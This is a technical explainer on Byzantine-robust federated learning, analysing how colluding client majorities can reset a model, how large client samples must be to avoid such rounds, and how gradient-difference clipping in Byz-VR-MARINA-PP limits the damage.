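| 50 | Honest | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.0013 |
| 51 | Attackers | −99.5 | 10 | 50 |
| 52 | Honest | 10 | 9 | 40.5 |

The attackers needed a vector of −99.5 to undo 50 rounds, and would need about −100 to undo a thousand. The vector's length depends on how far the model is from its starting point, and the later rounds hardly change that distance, although they may take most of the training time.

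The attack requires little information. The server sends x to every client it samples. Attackers who missed the first round can reset the model to the earliest version they received. If their estimate of γ is slightly off, the model still ends up near the target.

### Do attackers need to know that they hold the majority?

Colluding attackers can count how many of them the server has sampled. If they also know the sample size, they can tell whether they have a majority without seeing any honest updates. This method is less reliable when each client joins independently, because the sample size then varies and the server may not announce it.

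If the server keeps no records, the attackers do not need to count how many of them were sampled. Suppose the attackers in the quadratic example send the reset vector every time they are sampled. When two of the five sampled clients are attackers, the median is an honest value and the attack has no effect. When three are, the model returns to 10, just as it would if they had waited for a majority. Against the trimmed mean with m = 1, attacking every time might even work better than waiting, because two attackers are enough to get a large part of the reset through.

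Waiting for a majority also helps attackers against a server that keeps records. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, describe earlier methods that track each client's behaviour over many rounds and filter out those that deviate. A client that sent an absurd vector every round would soon stand out, but one that behaves perfectly until its group gains a majority has a clean record. By the time the server has reason to suspect it, the attack has already returned the model to its starting point. Attackers could also stay silent in rounds where they lack a majority, which would attract little attention in a system where phones often drop out.

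Because shift-back attackers behave honestly when they are a minority, any training failure must come from the rounds where they are a majority. They could do more damage by also adding small biases that look like noise when they are a minority, as in *A Little Is Enough*, and still resetting the model when they are a majority.

### One setback or repeated resets

Allouah and colleagues consider a run safe only if no round exceeds the rule's tolerance. This condition is right for a guarantee, since nothing limits what attackers do in a single bad round, but it is stricter than many real runs would need. In the quadratic example, the model recovers from the reset in another 50 honest rounds, so the attackers have set training back by 50 rounds. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, also notes that when a single attacker distorts a plain average, the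 effect lasts only a few epochs (passes through the training data), and possibly only one.

The harm from a single reset depends mostly on when it happens. With 10% attackers in a large population and samples of ten, 7.1% of 500-round runs include an attacker-majority round. Only 0.7% of runs have one in the last 50 rounds, which is too late for the quadratic model to recover fully.

Frequent resets are a different matter. In Malinovsky and colleagues' setting, attackers have a majority in a share q = 3.2% of rounds, or once in 31 rounds on average. If every such round sends the quadratic model back to 10, its average loss in the long run is

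50q / (1 − 0.81 · (1 − q)) ≈ 7.4

where 0.81 is the factor by which an honest round shrinks the loss. Without attackers the loss would go to zero. With them it stays at 7.4 on average, however long training continues.

Resets do more harm when training is slower. If γ is 0.01 instead of 0.1, each honest round shrinks the loss by only 2%, and the long-run average loss rises to about 31, more than half the starting loss of 50. Large models often need thousands of rounds, so a reset every 31 rounds would keep them close to where they began. This happened in Malinovsky and colleagues' experiment, where the method without clipping stayed at the starting point.

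The harm from bad rounds also depends on what the attackers send. If they only reverse the sign of the honest gradient, an attacker-majority round multiplies x by 1.1 instead of 0.9. At the same 3.2% rate of such rounds, the quadratic model still converges, in less than 7% more rounds. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) simulated sign reversal with 200 clients, 15% of them attackers, and an average of six clients per round. The coordinate-wise median settled at a squared error of about 0.01 rather than diverging. When about 60 clients took part, the error was less than 0.001. The simulation is simple and tests a weak attack, so it does not show that the median would withstand resets.

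A single round can also do effectively permanent damage if the attackers push the model somewhere worse than the starting point. On the quadratic loss, the gradient grows with distance, so even a model pushed out to 100 billion comes back to 10 in about 220 honest rounds. Some other losses flatten out far from the minimum. For f(x) = x²/(1 + x²), the gradient at x = 1,000 is about 0.000000002, and with γ = 0.1 the model would take more than a trillion rounds to return. An operator who noticed the damage could restore a saved copy of the model, but noticing it requires a trustworthy way to measure the model's quality.

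### Why momentum on the clients does not help

Client momentum lowers ρ², the spread of the honest vectors, but this does not help in a round where attackers are the majority and the rule's guarantee no longer applies. In the example with +1 and −1, the honest inputs were identical, so ρ² was already zero, yet three attackers still decided the output.

Attackers also don't have to compute a running average, because the algorithm of Karimireddy and colleagues lets them send any vector in place of their momentum. In round 51 of the quadratic example, two honest clients might send momentum close to 0.1 while three attackers send −99.5. The median is −99.5, as before.

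Most of the honest clients' history is on machines that the server did not sample, and, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the rule receives only what the sampled clients send. The server could instead keep a running average of its own past outputs, but if the newest output has a weight of 0.1, the attackers can send a vector about ten times as long to have the same effect.

Momentum can even slow the recovery. After the reset to 10, an honest client whose old momentum is about 0.05 computes a new momentum of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 10, or roughly 1.05, although the gradient is now 10. The first honest step therefore takes the model to about 9.9 instead of 9. A client that the server rarely samples needs many rounds to replace its outdated momentum.

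Dorfman and colleagues describe a similar problem with clients that switch between honest and faulty behavior. After a faulty client recovers, its momentum still contains the gradients it computed while faulty, and in theory momentum has to average over on the order of √T rounds, where T is the total number of training rounds. Their method uses a much shorter history, about log T rounds on average, and tolerates a limited number of switches. It still assumes that attackers are a minority in every round.

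## How many clients must be sampled to avoid such rounds?

An operator can keep a standard robust rule and sample enough clients each round that attackers almost never exceed the share it tolerates. In the earliest analysis of robust training with client sampling, Data and Diggavi assumed a limit on that share without calculating how many clients would be needed to stay within it. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data* (2021) lets the server choose any subset of clients and assumes that attackers make up less than a third of it in every round. The earlier version, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (2020), set the limit at a quarter.

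The assumption is certain to hold only if the attackers in the whole population number less than a third of one sample. Data and Diggavi call this the worst case and rightly argue that a server can't be expected to select every attacker in every round. But the assumption must hold in every round, and it can fail when the server selects only some of the attackers. Suppose 20% of a large population are attackers and the server samples 30 clients per round. On average six of the 30 are attackers, but in 6.1% of rounds at least ten are, which is a third or more of the sample. The chance of getting through 100 rounds without such a sample is about 0.2%.

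Their theorem includes a probability of failure, but this comes from noise in the gradients, not from the choice of clients. With attackers at 10% of each sample and 500 rounds of communication, the server must sample about 3,500 clients before the bound on this probability falls to 1%. If clients compute gradients on all their data, this source of failure disappears, but the assumption about attackers remains.

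### Federated averaging with a robust rule

Allouah and colleagues calculated how large the sample must be, assuming only a known limit on the attackers' share of all clients. Their algorithm, FedRo, is federated averaging with a robust rule of tolerance m in place of the average. Each honest client in the sample takes K gradient steps and returns the difference between its final model and the one it received. The server applies the rule to the s differences, multiplies the result by a step size, and adds it to the model.

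The analysis applies to any rule that meets the earlier worst-case definition of robustness with constant κ, so it requires at most m sampled attackers in every one of the T rounds.

### From a tail bound to a sample size

An exact hypergeometric calculation gives the chance of exceeding m, but it does not show how the required sample depends on the other quantities. Allouah and colleagues used a simpler upper bound, built on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two coins that land heads with probabilities α and β, it is

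D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

It is zero when α = β and grows as they move apart. If A is the number of attackers in a sample and α is larger than their share b/n of the population, then

P(A ≥ αs) ≤ exp(−s · D(α, b/n))

If 10% of clients are attackers, D(1/2, 0.1) is 0.511, so the chance that attackers fill at least half of the sample is at most 0.6% when ten clients are sampled and 0.004% when twenty are. Each additional sampled client multiplies the bound by 0.6.

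The next step is to cover the whole run. The chance that something goes wrong in at least one of T rounds is at most the sum of the chances for the individual rounds, so the server multiplies the bound by T. If ε is the chance of failure that the operator will accept, it is enough that

s ≥ ln(T/ε) / D(m/s, b/n)

This is awkward to use because s appears on both sides. Allouah and colleagues showed that a suitable m below s/2 always exists once s reaches

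s_min = ⌈ln(4T/ε) / D(1/2, b/n)⌉ + 2

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The 4 and the added 2 are there because m has to be a whole number below s/2. If the result is larger than n, the server simply samples everyone.

For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, ε is 0.01 and ln(4T/ε) is ln(200,000), or 12.21. With 10% attackers, the divergence is 0.511. Dividing 12.21 by 0.511 gives 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives 26 clients. The same calculation gives 57 clients with 20% attackers, where the divergence is 0.223, and 601 with 40%, where it is only 0.0204.

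The table compares these sizes with the smallest sizes that keep the exact risk below 1% in a large population, if the server always uses the highest tolerance below one half. The last column lists a larger size, explained below, at which the error due to attackers reaches its best possible order.

| Attackers among all clients | Minimum from the formula | Minimum by exact calculation | Order-optimal size |
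|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 26 | 17 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 39 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 97 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 413 | 1,223 |
| 45% | 2,431 | about 1,680 | 4,885 |

The exact minimum sample sizes are all odd. An even sample can contain equal numbers of attackers and honest clients, which no aggregation rule tolerates, so adding one client to an odd sample can slightly raise the risk. With 10% attackers, for example, a sample of 17 clients meets the 1% target but a sample of 18 just misses it.

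At attacker shares of 10% or above, the formula gives a sample size about 40% to 50% larger than necessary. That excess is modest for a formula that fits on one line, but an operator who can run the exact calculation has no reason to accept it.

The formula does not depend on the size of the population, so a sample of 57 is enough for 20% attackers whether there are a thousand clients or a billion. The risk depends on the number of clients sampled, not the percentage. Otsuka and colleagues report that existing methods fail when 20% of clients are attackers and 10% take part in each round, but a 10% sample of 150 clients is only 15, which is too few, while the same percentage of 1,000 clients gives a sample of 100, which is enough. Google's production system used a few hundred phones per round, and by the formula, 300 are enough for 500 rounds with up to 35% attackers.

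The number of rounds has little effect on the required sample size because it appears inside a logarithm. With 10% attackers, the minimum rises from 26 clients for 500 rounds to 31 for 5,000 and 41 for a million.

### Why the numbers explode near one half

When attackers make up 10% of the population, each additional sampled client cuts the bound on the chance of a tie or an attacker majority by 40%. The reduction is 20% when attackers make up 20% of the population, 2% at 40%, and 0.5% at 45%.

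Let η be the gap between one half and the attackers' share. When the gap is small, D(1/2, b/n) is close to 2η², so the required sample is roughly

ln(4T/ε) / (2η²)

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the required sample, as happens in the table between 40% and 45%. This is because the attackers' share of a random sample typically differs from their share of the population by about 1/(2√s). Keeping the risk below 1% over 500 rounds requires a gap about four times as large as this typical difference, and halving that difference takes four times as many clients.

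Allouah and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For a fixed share of attackers and a large enough population, the chance of exceeding the tolerance at least once is greater than ε if

s < ln(T/(3ε)) / (D(1/2, b/n) + 2) − 1

This bound and the minimum both grow with the logarithm of T, but their values are far apart. For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the lower bound rules out only samples of up to two clients when 10% are attackers, and up to three when 20% or 40% are. Because of the 2 added in its denominator, the bound does not show the steep rise in required sample size as the share of attackers nears one half, which the exact calculation confirms. The bound also concerns only whether too many attackers appear in some round, so a method that limits the damage from such a round might still succeed with a smaller sample.

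### How to choose the tolerance

After fixing s, the server must choose m. If m is too low, some rounds will include more than m attackers, but a high m weakens the guarantee in every round. Allouah and colleagues recommend the smallest m that satisfies the tail bound, which a computer can find almost instantly.

For samples of 26 clients drawn from a population with 10% attackers, they used m = 11, although the average sample contains only 2.6 attackers. This is the smallest m for which the bound shows that 12 or more attackers are sufficiently unlikely. Their printed condition is slightly stricter and gives m = 12. In their experiment, with 15 attackers among 150 clients, the exact calculation would have allowed m = 9 at the same 99% confidence. The smaller m helps because κ must be at least m/(s − 2m), which is 2.75 for m = 11 and 1.13 for m = 9.

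Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) showed in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that if the number of attackers in a round, *a*, exceeds *m*, even by one, a rule that is robust to up to *m* attackers can have an unlimited error. They constructed problems on which training then diverges from any starting point. The trimmed mean is one such rule, as the example with five inputs showed.

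If m is at least a, the best κ that any rule designed for m can achieve is, up to a constant factor,

m / (s − a − m)

This is not zero even when a = 0, so protecting against attackers reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) had studied that special case in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* and found the same conflict.

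Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, all of which took part in every round. The server used a trimmed mean, and the attackers sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 10.

| Tolerance m | Different data, no attackers | Different data, 4 attackers | Similar data, no attackers | Similar data, 4 attackers |
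|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 80.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 11.5 | 78.3 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 77.9 | 74.0 |

Setting m one too low ruined the model whether the clients' data were similar or very different. Setting it three too high lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points when the data were very different, but by less than 2 when they were similar. An operator who is unsure should therefore choose a higher m, especially if the clients' data are similar.

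When clients are sampled, the number of attackers changes from round to round. The number the rule is set to tolerate, m, has to cover the worst of several hundred rounds, so it is too high in nearly all the others. In a typical round with 26 clients and three attackers, a rule set to tolerate 11 has a best possible κ of about 0.92. A rule set to tolerate three could reach 0.15, but the server has no count of the attackers in each round.

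### When larger samples stop helping

Larger samples reduce this waste because their share of attackers varies less. The next table shows the tolerance the tail bound allows for 10% attackers, 500 rounds and 99% confidence.

| Clients sampled | Tolerance m | m as a share of the sample | Smallest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11 | 42% | 2.75 |
| 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.54 |
| 369 | 66 | 18% | 0.28 |
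| 1,000 | 146 | 15% | 0.21 |

Increasing the sample from 26 clients to 100 cuts the smallest possible κ to a fifth of its value, but increasing it from 369 to 1,000 cuts that minimum by only about a quarter. Even if every client took part, κ could not fall below 0.125.

Allouah and colleagues call this diminishing returns and give a size at which it sets in:

s_opt = ⌈max{1/(1/2 − b/n)², 3/(b/n)} · ln(4T/ε)⌉ + 2

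From that sample size on, m/s is at most a constant multiple of b/n. For attacker shares below one eighth, the paper's proof gives a multiple of at most 7/3. At these sample sizes, the error due to attackers has the best possible order, so a larger sample can lower it only by a constant factor. In the paper's example of 1,000 clients with about 20% attackers, sampling a fifth of the clients is enough.

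The order-optimal sample size is smallest when attackers are about 23% of the population, and it rises on either side of that share. It is 186 clients when attackers are 20% of the population and 3,664 when they are 1%, because "order-optimal" means an error proportional to the attackers' share, which is a much stricter standard at 1%. If the server only needs to avoid sampling too many attackers, ten clients are enough at 1%.

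### Did training fail where the formula predicted?

The formula can be checked against the FEMNIST experiment described earlier, in which 30 of 150 clients were attackers and training failed with samples below 30. Allouah and colleagues tried sample sizes from 1 to 56 in steps of five, so the observed threshold lies between 26 and 31, while the formula gives 57.

Most of the difference arises because the formula is conservative. With 20% attackers, the exact minimum sample is 39 clients in a large population and 29 in a population of 150, so the observed threshold roughly matches the exact calculation. Allouah and colleagues present the result as support for their lower bound, but that bound rules out only samples of up to three clients, so almost any threshold would have been consistent with it.

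The experiment was also designed so that a single bad round would ruin the model. When attackers stayed within the tolerance, they sent updates with the sign reversed. When they exceeded it, the simulation set every parameter of the model to zero. This kind of neural network can't recover from that, because when all its weights are zero, the gradient is zero for everything except the biases of the last layer. The experiment therefore measures how often attackers exceed the tolerance, but not how much harm a realistic attack would do in such a round.

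With the tolerances they used, the exact chance of at least one excess round is 88% for samples of 16, 61% for 21, 6% for 26 and 2% for 31. Most runs that sampled 26 clients should have had no excess round, so a failure at that size was either bad luck or had another cause. The sign-reversed updates may have caused it, because the rule's guarantee is weak even in ordinary rounds when the tolerance is 12 out of 26.

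In another set of experiments, 15 of the 150 clients were attackers. The server used the sample sizes from the formula, 26 for 500 rounds on FEMNIST and 29 for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10, with tolerances of 11 and 13 respectively. It applied nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, and then took a trimmed mean. Mixing replaces each update with the average of the s − m updates closest to it, including itself, to bring honest updates closer together.

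The attackers reversed the sign of their updates, sent a vector pointing against the honest average (an attack called "fall of empires"), hid a small bias in the noise as in *A Little Is Enough*, or copied one honest client. These strategies are reasonable tests of a robust rule against a minority of attackers, but they can't show what happens when the sampling guarantee fails. In the FEMNIST setting, the chance of drawing more than 11 attackers even once in 500 rounds is about 1 in 100,000.

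### The error that remains, and why local steps help

Suppose that no round exceeds the tolerance. Leaving out constants and terms that shrink faster, Allouah and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient over the run is at most

√(L · (f(x₀) − f*) · (σ²/K + ζ²) / (sT)) + κ · (σ²/K + ζ²)

The square root is the usual error from training with noisy gradients, and it shrinks as the server samples more clients or runs more rounds. The second part is the error floor, which comes from heterogeneity and gradient noise. No method can remove the error from heterogeneity in general, but methods with momentum can remove the error from gradient noise when every client participates.

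Momentum helps little here because a client's running average is useful only if the client takes part often. If a server samples 300 of 10 million phones per round, each phone takes part about once every 33,000 rounds. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any method can remove the part of the error floor caused by noise in this setting.

Local steps can at least reduce the noise part of the floor. A client that takes K steps computes K gradients on different random batches and returns a difference equal to the step size times their sum. Dividing by K and the step size gives an average of K noisy gradients, whose variance is about σ²/K. Honest updates then agree more closely, so attackers have a harder time passing off malicious updates as noisy honest ones. Going from 5 local steps to 35 cuts the noise part to a seventh.

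This works only if the client's step size shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Otherwise, each client moves far towards the optimum for its own data, and the honest updates spread apart. The extra steps also take computing time and do not reduce the part of the error floor that comes from heterogeneity. In Data and Diggavi's analysis, by contrast, the error floor grows in proportion to the number of local steps and does not vanish even when there are no attackers.

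Allouah and colleagues varied K from 5 to 35 and found that accuracy against the stronger attacks rose as K increased. The FEMNIST runs in this test had 30 attackers and sampled 26 clients per round, less than half of the 57 that the formula requires. None of the four attacks resets the model, so an occasional round in which attackers exceeded the tolerance would probably have done limited harm.

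### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers a fixed number of rounds, which the operator must choose in advance. Suppose 10% of a large population are attackers, and each round samples 26 clients and tolerates up to 11 attackers. The exact chance that at least one round exceeds this limit is 0.13% over 500 rounds but 22% over 100,000. A service that trains indefinitely will eventually have such a round unless it keeps enlarging the sample.

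The operator also needs a reliable upper limit on the attackers' share of the clients the server actually draws from. Suppose the server uses the same settings but the true share is 20%, perhaps because honest phones are often offline. The chance of at least one excess round in 500 is then 69%, instead of the 1% the operator had accepted. Planning for 20% would have taken 31 more clients per round, which is feasible for a server that can reach thousands of phones but impossible for one with only 40 clients available.

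If an excess round occurs, the theorem does not apply. Its bound on the gradient is an average over runs without such a round, so it does not limit the damage in runs that have one.

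## How does clipping limit the damage of one round?

When attackers hold a majority of the sample, a robust rule returns roughly what they send. Clipping does not change that, but it caps the length of what they can send. To clip a vector v to the radius λ, the server computes

clip(v, λ) = min(1, λ/‖v‖) · v

Clipping shrinks a vector longer than λ to length λ, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter vectors unchanged. How well this protects training depends on which vectors the server clips and how it chooses λ.

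### Why clipping gradients at a fixed radius is not enough

The simplest plan is to clip every gradient to the same radius before aggregation. In the earlier quadratic example, with loss f(x) = x²/2, starting point 10 and step size 0.1, attackers had to send a gradient of −99.5 to undo 50 rounds of training. With a radius of 1, the server clips it to −1, which moves the model by 0.1.

Near the minimum, the honest gradient, which equals x, shrinks towards zero, but the attackers can still send a vector of length 1. At x = 0.001, an honest round moves the model by 0.0001, while an attacker-majority round can move it by 0.1, a thousand times as far. Honest clients then need 44 rounds to bring x back to 0.001.

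A smaller clipping radius reduces the damage but slows training, because it also shortens honest clients' gradients while the model is far from the minimum. The figures in the table are for attackers who always push the model away from the minimum and who hold a majority in 3.2% of rounds, which is the rate when 5 of 20 clients are attackers and the server samples 4.

| Radius | Honest rounds before honest gradients fit within the radius | Average loss in the long run |
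|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 0.000014 |
| 0.01 | 9,990 | 0.00000014 |

Without clipping, attackers who reset the model kept the average loss at 7.4, so even clipping at a radius of 1 is a large improvement. It still leaves some error that longer training cannot remove.

The server could shrink the radius as training proceeds, but it would have to know how fast the honest gradients are shrinking. Attackers sometimes control its only source of that information. For example, if the server set the radius in proportion to the length of its last output, attackers with a majority in one round could send zeros. The output and the radius would then both be zero, and training would stop permanently.

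With real data, honest gradients may not shrink. Suppose four honest clients have losses (x − a)²/2, where a is 0 for three of them and 4 for the fourth. Their average loss is lowest at x = 1, where the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and −3. Clipping at radius 1 turns the −3 into −1, so the average gradient is 0.5 instead of 0, and training settles at x = 1/3 even without an attack. Noise from random batches can cause a similar bias. To avoid this bias, the radius must exceed the length of the longest honest gradient at the solution, but attackers can then send gradients as long as the radius throughout training.

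### Clipping around an earlier estimate

Centered clipping, or CenteredClip, measures each gradient from a reference point v instead of from zero. A natural choice for v is the output of the previous round. The new output is

v_new = v + (1/s) · Σ clip(gᵢ − v, λ)

and the server can repeat the calculation with v_new in place of v. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this rule meets their definition of robustness, which promises nothing in an attacker-majority round.

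As the five-input example showed, clipping limits how far attackers can move the output even when they form a majority. With k repetitions, the output stays within kλ of the starting point v, which is useful only if v was close to the honest mean. After one bad round, the output is slightly off, and the next round uses it as v.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, with one, three and five repetitions, and found good accuracy throughout, even without momentum. The exact radius evidently matters little when every round has an honest majority, but it would matter a great deal in an attacker-majority round, because the limit on movement ranges from 0.1 to 5,000 across these settings.

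A fixed radius also causes the same difficulty here as with ordinary gradients. An honest client's deviation from v includes the noise of its batch and the peculiarities of its data, and neither disappears as the model improves. The server therefore cannot keep reducing λ without clipping honest contributions.

### Why gradient differences are easier to clip

Honest gradients may stay long, but from one model to the next they change little if the model has moved little. This is what the smoothness constant L expresses:

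‖∇fᵢ(x_new) − ∇fᵢ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x_new − x‖

The four clients above have very different gradients at x = 1, but if the model moves from 1 to 1.1, every client's gradient rises by exactly 0.1. The bound on this change also applies when clients use random batches, provided that each client computes both gradients on the same batch and the bound holds for every training example.

A clipping radius of L times the length of the last step is therefore large enough to leave every honest client's difference unchanged, however much the clients' data differ. The radius also shrinks as training settles and the steps get shorter. The server can compute the radius itself from the distance it just moved the model, without relying on the clients to report it, but it needs a value for L.

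The server has to keep a running estimate g of the overall gradient and add each round's aggregated difference to it, because the differences alone do not determine which way to move. In *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues had already built such a method, Byz-VR-MARINA, for the case where every client participates in every round. Every client sends a gradient difference in each round, except that with a small probability p they all send their full gradients instead.

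Like momentum, running estimates built from differences were meant to reduce the noise that can conceal an attack. SAGA, an older method that remembers past gradients for each training example, also reduces noise, but its analysis requires estimates that are correct on average, and robust rules do not preserve that property. The analysis of running estimates does not require it. Gorbunov and colleagues proved that when all honest clients have the same data, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/T, with no error floor.

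That proof depends on an honest majority in every round. If the server sampled clients, attackers could form a majority in one round and add a vector of any length to g.

### One round of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP

Malinovsky and colleagues extended the method to partial participation, hence the added PP. They changed it so that the server receives messages from a random sample of clients and clips their gradient differences. The server keeps the current model x and the estimate g, and one round goes as follows.

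1. The server tosses a biased coin that makes this a full-gradient round with probability p.
2. It samples s clients at random, or a larger number s_full if this is a full-gradient round.
3. It announces g and the result of the toss, and the new model is x_new = x − γg.
4. The clipping radius is λ = α · ‖x_new − x‖, where α is a fixed multiplier.
5. In an ordinary round, each honest client in the sample picks a random batch, computes its gradient at x_new and at x, and sends the difference. In a full-gradient round, it sends its gradient at x_new, computed on all its data.
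6. In an ordinary round, the server clips the differences to length λ, applies a robust rule to them and adds the result to g. In a full-gradient round, it applies the rule to the unclipped gradients, and the result replaces g.

In the published listing, the clients clip, but Malinovsky and colleagues point out that the server can do it instead, since attackers would ignore an instruction to clip. The server in the listing also sends g to every client in every round, so that they all have the current model. A server that contacts only the sampled clients could send them both x and x_new.

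In the quadratic example L is 1. Let α be 2, and suppose the model is at 10 and the estimate is exact, so g = 10. With γ = 0.1, the new model is 9, so the step has length 1 and the radius is 2. Honest clients send 9 − 10 = −1, which is within the radius, and g becomes 9, the exact gradient at the new model. If attackers control the round, they can add anything between −2 and 2 to g. Their most damaging choice is 2, which makes the estimate 12 instead of 9.

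The same attackers can do far less damage late in training. After 50 honest rounds the model is at 0.0515, the next step has length 0.0052 and the radius is 0.0103. To return the model to 10, the attackers would need to make g about −99.5, but the lowest value they can give it is 0.0412. The correct value is 0.0464, so the model still moves towards the minimum, only slightly more slowly.

### How much error one bad round can add

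The general bound follows in a few lines. Let e = g − ∇f(x) be the error of the estimate before the round, and let u be the vector that the robust rule returns. The new estimate is g + u, so its error is

e_new = g + u − ∇f(x_new) = e + u − (∇f(x_new) − ∇f(x))

Two vectors have been added to the old error. The second, the true change in the gradient, has length at most L · ‖x_new − x‖. The first depends on the attackers, but every input to the rule has been clipped to λ. If the rule's output is never longer than F times its longest input, then u has length at most Fλ = Fα · ‖x_new − x‖. Altogether,

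‖e_new‖ ≤ ‖e‖ + (L + Fα) · ‖x_new − x‖

Since the step is −γg, the added error is at most (L + Fα) · γ times the length of the current estimate. With α = 2L, F = 1 and γ = 0.01/L, the bound is 3L · 0.01/L, or 3% of that length.

Attackers contribute 2 of those 3 percentage points directly, and the third comes from their ability to withhold the correction that honest clients would have made. The next step can be at most 2% longer than the last one, and its direction can change by little more than one degree. The derivation does not require an honest client in the sample, so the bound holds even when the only client sampled is an attacker.

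The derivation needs a value for F. Krum returns one of its inputs, and the geometric median lies among them, so F is 1 for both. For the coordinate-wise median, Malinovsky and colleagues use F = √d, where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, F is 1,000, and the 3% would become 2,001%.

This value is much too pessimistic. In each coordinate, at least half of the inputs are at least as far from zero as the median. The squared length of the median is therefore at most twice the average squared length of the inputs, so F is at most √2 for a model of any size. The bound for the coordinate-wise median is then 3.8% instead of 3%.

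### Why the server needs full-gradient rounds

Clipping limits the size of each new error but does not remove errors already in the estimate. Differences sent by honest clients cannot correct those errors, because the differences measure only how the gradient has changed. In the late-training example, attackers left g too low by 0.0052. Each later honest round adds the correct change to g, so g stays too low by 0.0052.

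Without a correction, the model would settle at 0.0052, where g is zero but the gradient is not. The radius would shrink to zero along with the steps, so neither attackers nor honest clients could move the model further. The remaining loss is tiny in this example, but a bad round at the start can leave an error of 3, and the model would then settle at a loss of 4.5.

A full-gradient round discards the old estimate and all its errors. If honest clients have the same data, their full gradients are identical because they don't depend on a random batch, and a robust rule returns that gradient exactly. If their data differ, the new estimate contains an error that depends on how much they differ.

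With p = 0.2, there are on average four ordinary rounds between full-gradient rounds. If 5 of 20 clients are attackers and the server samples 4 per round, 24.9% of ordinary rounds include more than the one attacker the rule tolerates. That is about one bad round per interval. At γ = 0.01/L, bad rounds therefore add an error of about 3% in a typical interval before the server clears it.

The server cannot clip in a full-gradient round without bringing back the problems of clipping ordinary gradients, so a bad full-gradient round is dangerous. If attackers set the gradient estimate g to −99.5 when the model is near 0, the model jumps to about 10. The false estimate persists, so the model keeps moving towards 100 in later honest rounds until the next full-gradient round. With an ordinary robust method, the model would start moving back from 10 immediately.

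The sample must therefore be large enough to guarantee that the share of attackers stays within the rule's tolerance. If the rule tolerates a share of at most δ, s_full must be at least b/δ. With 5 attackers and δ = 1/4, all 20 clients must be sampled, while a rule that tolerates 45% needs only 12. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved Simultaneously*, a shorter account of the method, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues have every client take part in these rounds.

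The condition is hard to meet in a large population. If 1% of 10 million phones were malicious, a full-gradient round would need more than 200,000 phones. Data and Diggavi's condition would require 300,000 in every round, whereas this method needs the large sample only in a fraction p of rounds. In the system with 20 clients, p = 0.2 gives an average of 7.2 participants per round.

An operator could instead accept a small risk and choose s_full with the tail bound used for ordinary robust rules. With 20% attackers, 500 rounds and p = 0.2, about 100 rounds would use full gradients, and sampling 50 clients in each would keep attackers below half in all of them with 99% confidence. The convergence theorem does not cover this variant, because attackers could do unlimited damage in the remaining 1% of cases.

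### What the convergence theorem promises

Malinovsky and colleagues proved that after T rounds, the average squared gradient is at most

2Φ₀/(γT) + 4Dζ²/p

provided that the step size γ stays below a limit. Φ₀ is the initial distance from the lowest loss, f(x₀) − f*, plus a penalty for any error in the first estimate. D is a constant that is roughly proportional to the share of attackers. When honest clients have the same data, ζ² is zero and the bound falls towards zero as training continues.

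The average covers every possible draw of clients, including draws made up entirely of attackers. Methods that rely on large samples do not protect against such draws.

The proof sets the progress of each step against the error it causes. For a smooth loss,

f(x_new) ≤ f(x) − (γ/2)‖∇f(x)‖² + (γ/2)‖e‖² − (1/(2γ) − L/2)‖x_new − x‖²

The loss goes down unless the estimate's error e is large. The last term grows with the length of the step, and the proof uses it to offset new errors. This works only if those errors are also proportional to the length of the step, which the choice of clipping radius ensures.

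To establish this, the proof handles three kinds of round separately and compares the server's estimate with a different ideal in each.

- In a good ordinary round, attackers are within the rule's tolerance. The ideal is the old estimate plus the average of the honest clients' clipped differences. The rule's usual guarantee limits how far the server can be from it, and the spread of honest differences is proportional to the step.
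- In a bad ordinary round, attackers exceed the tolerance and the rule guarantees nothing. The ideal is the old estimate plus the true change in the gradient. The squared distance from it is at most 2(L² + F²α²) · ‖x_new − x‖², which is the one-round bound in a slightly looser form.
- In a full-gradient round, the ideal is the average of the honest clients' full gradients, and the remaining error depends on heterogeneity.

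Weighting the three cases by their probabilities gives

E‖e_new‖² ≤ (1 − p/4)‖e‖² + (p/4) · A · L² · ‖x_new − x‖² + Dζ²

where the number A combines the errors from good and bad ordinary rounds. The first term says that old errors fade at a rate set by p. Adding the two inequalities, with weight 2γ/p on the second, shows that the reserve covers the new errors if

γ ≤ 1/(L(1 + √A))

A second version of the theorem covers losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value. The quadratic example satisfies it. Under this condition, the loss falls by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor that depends on heterogeneity.

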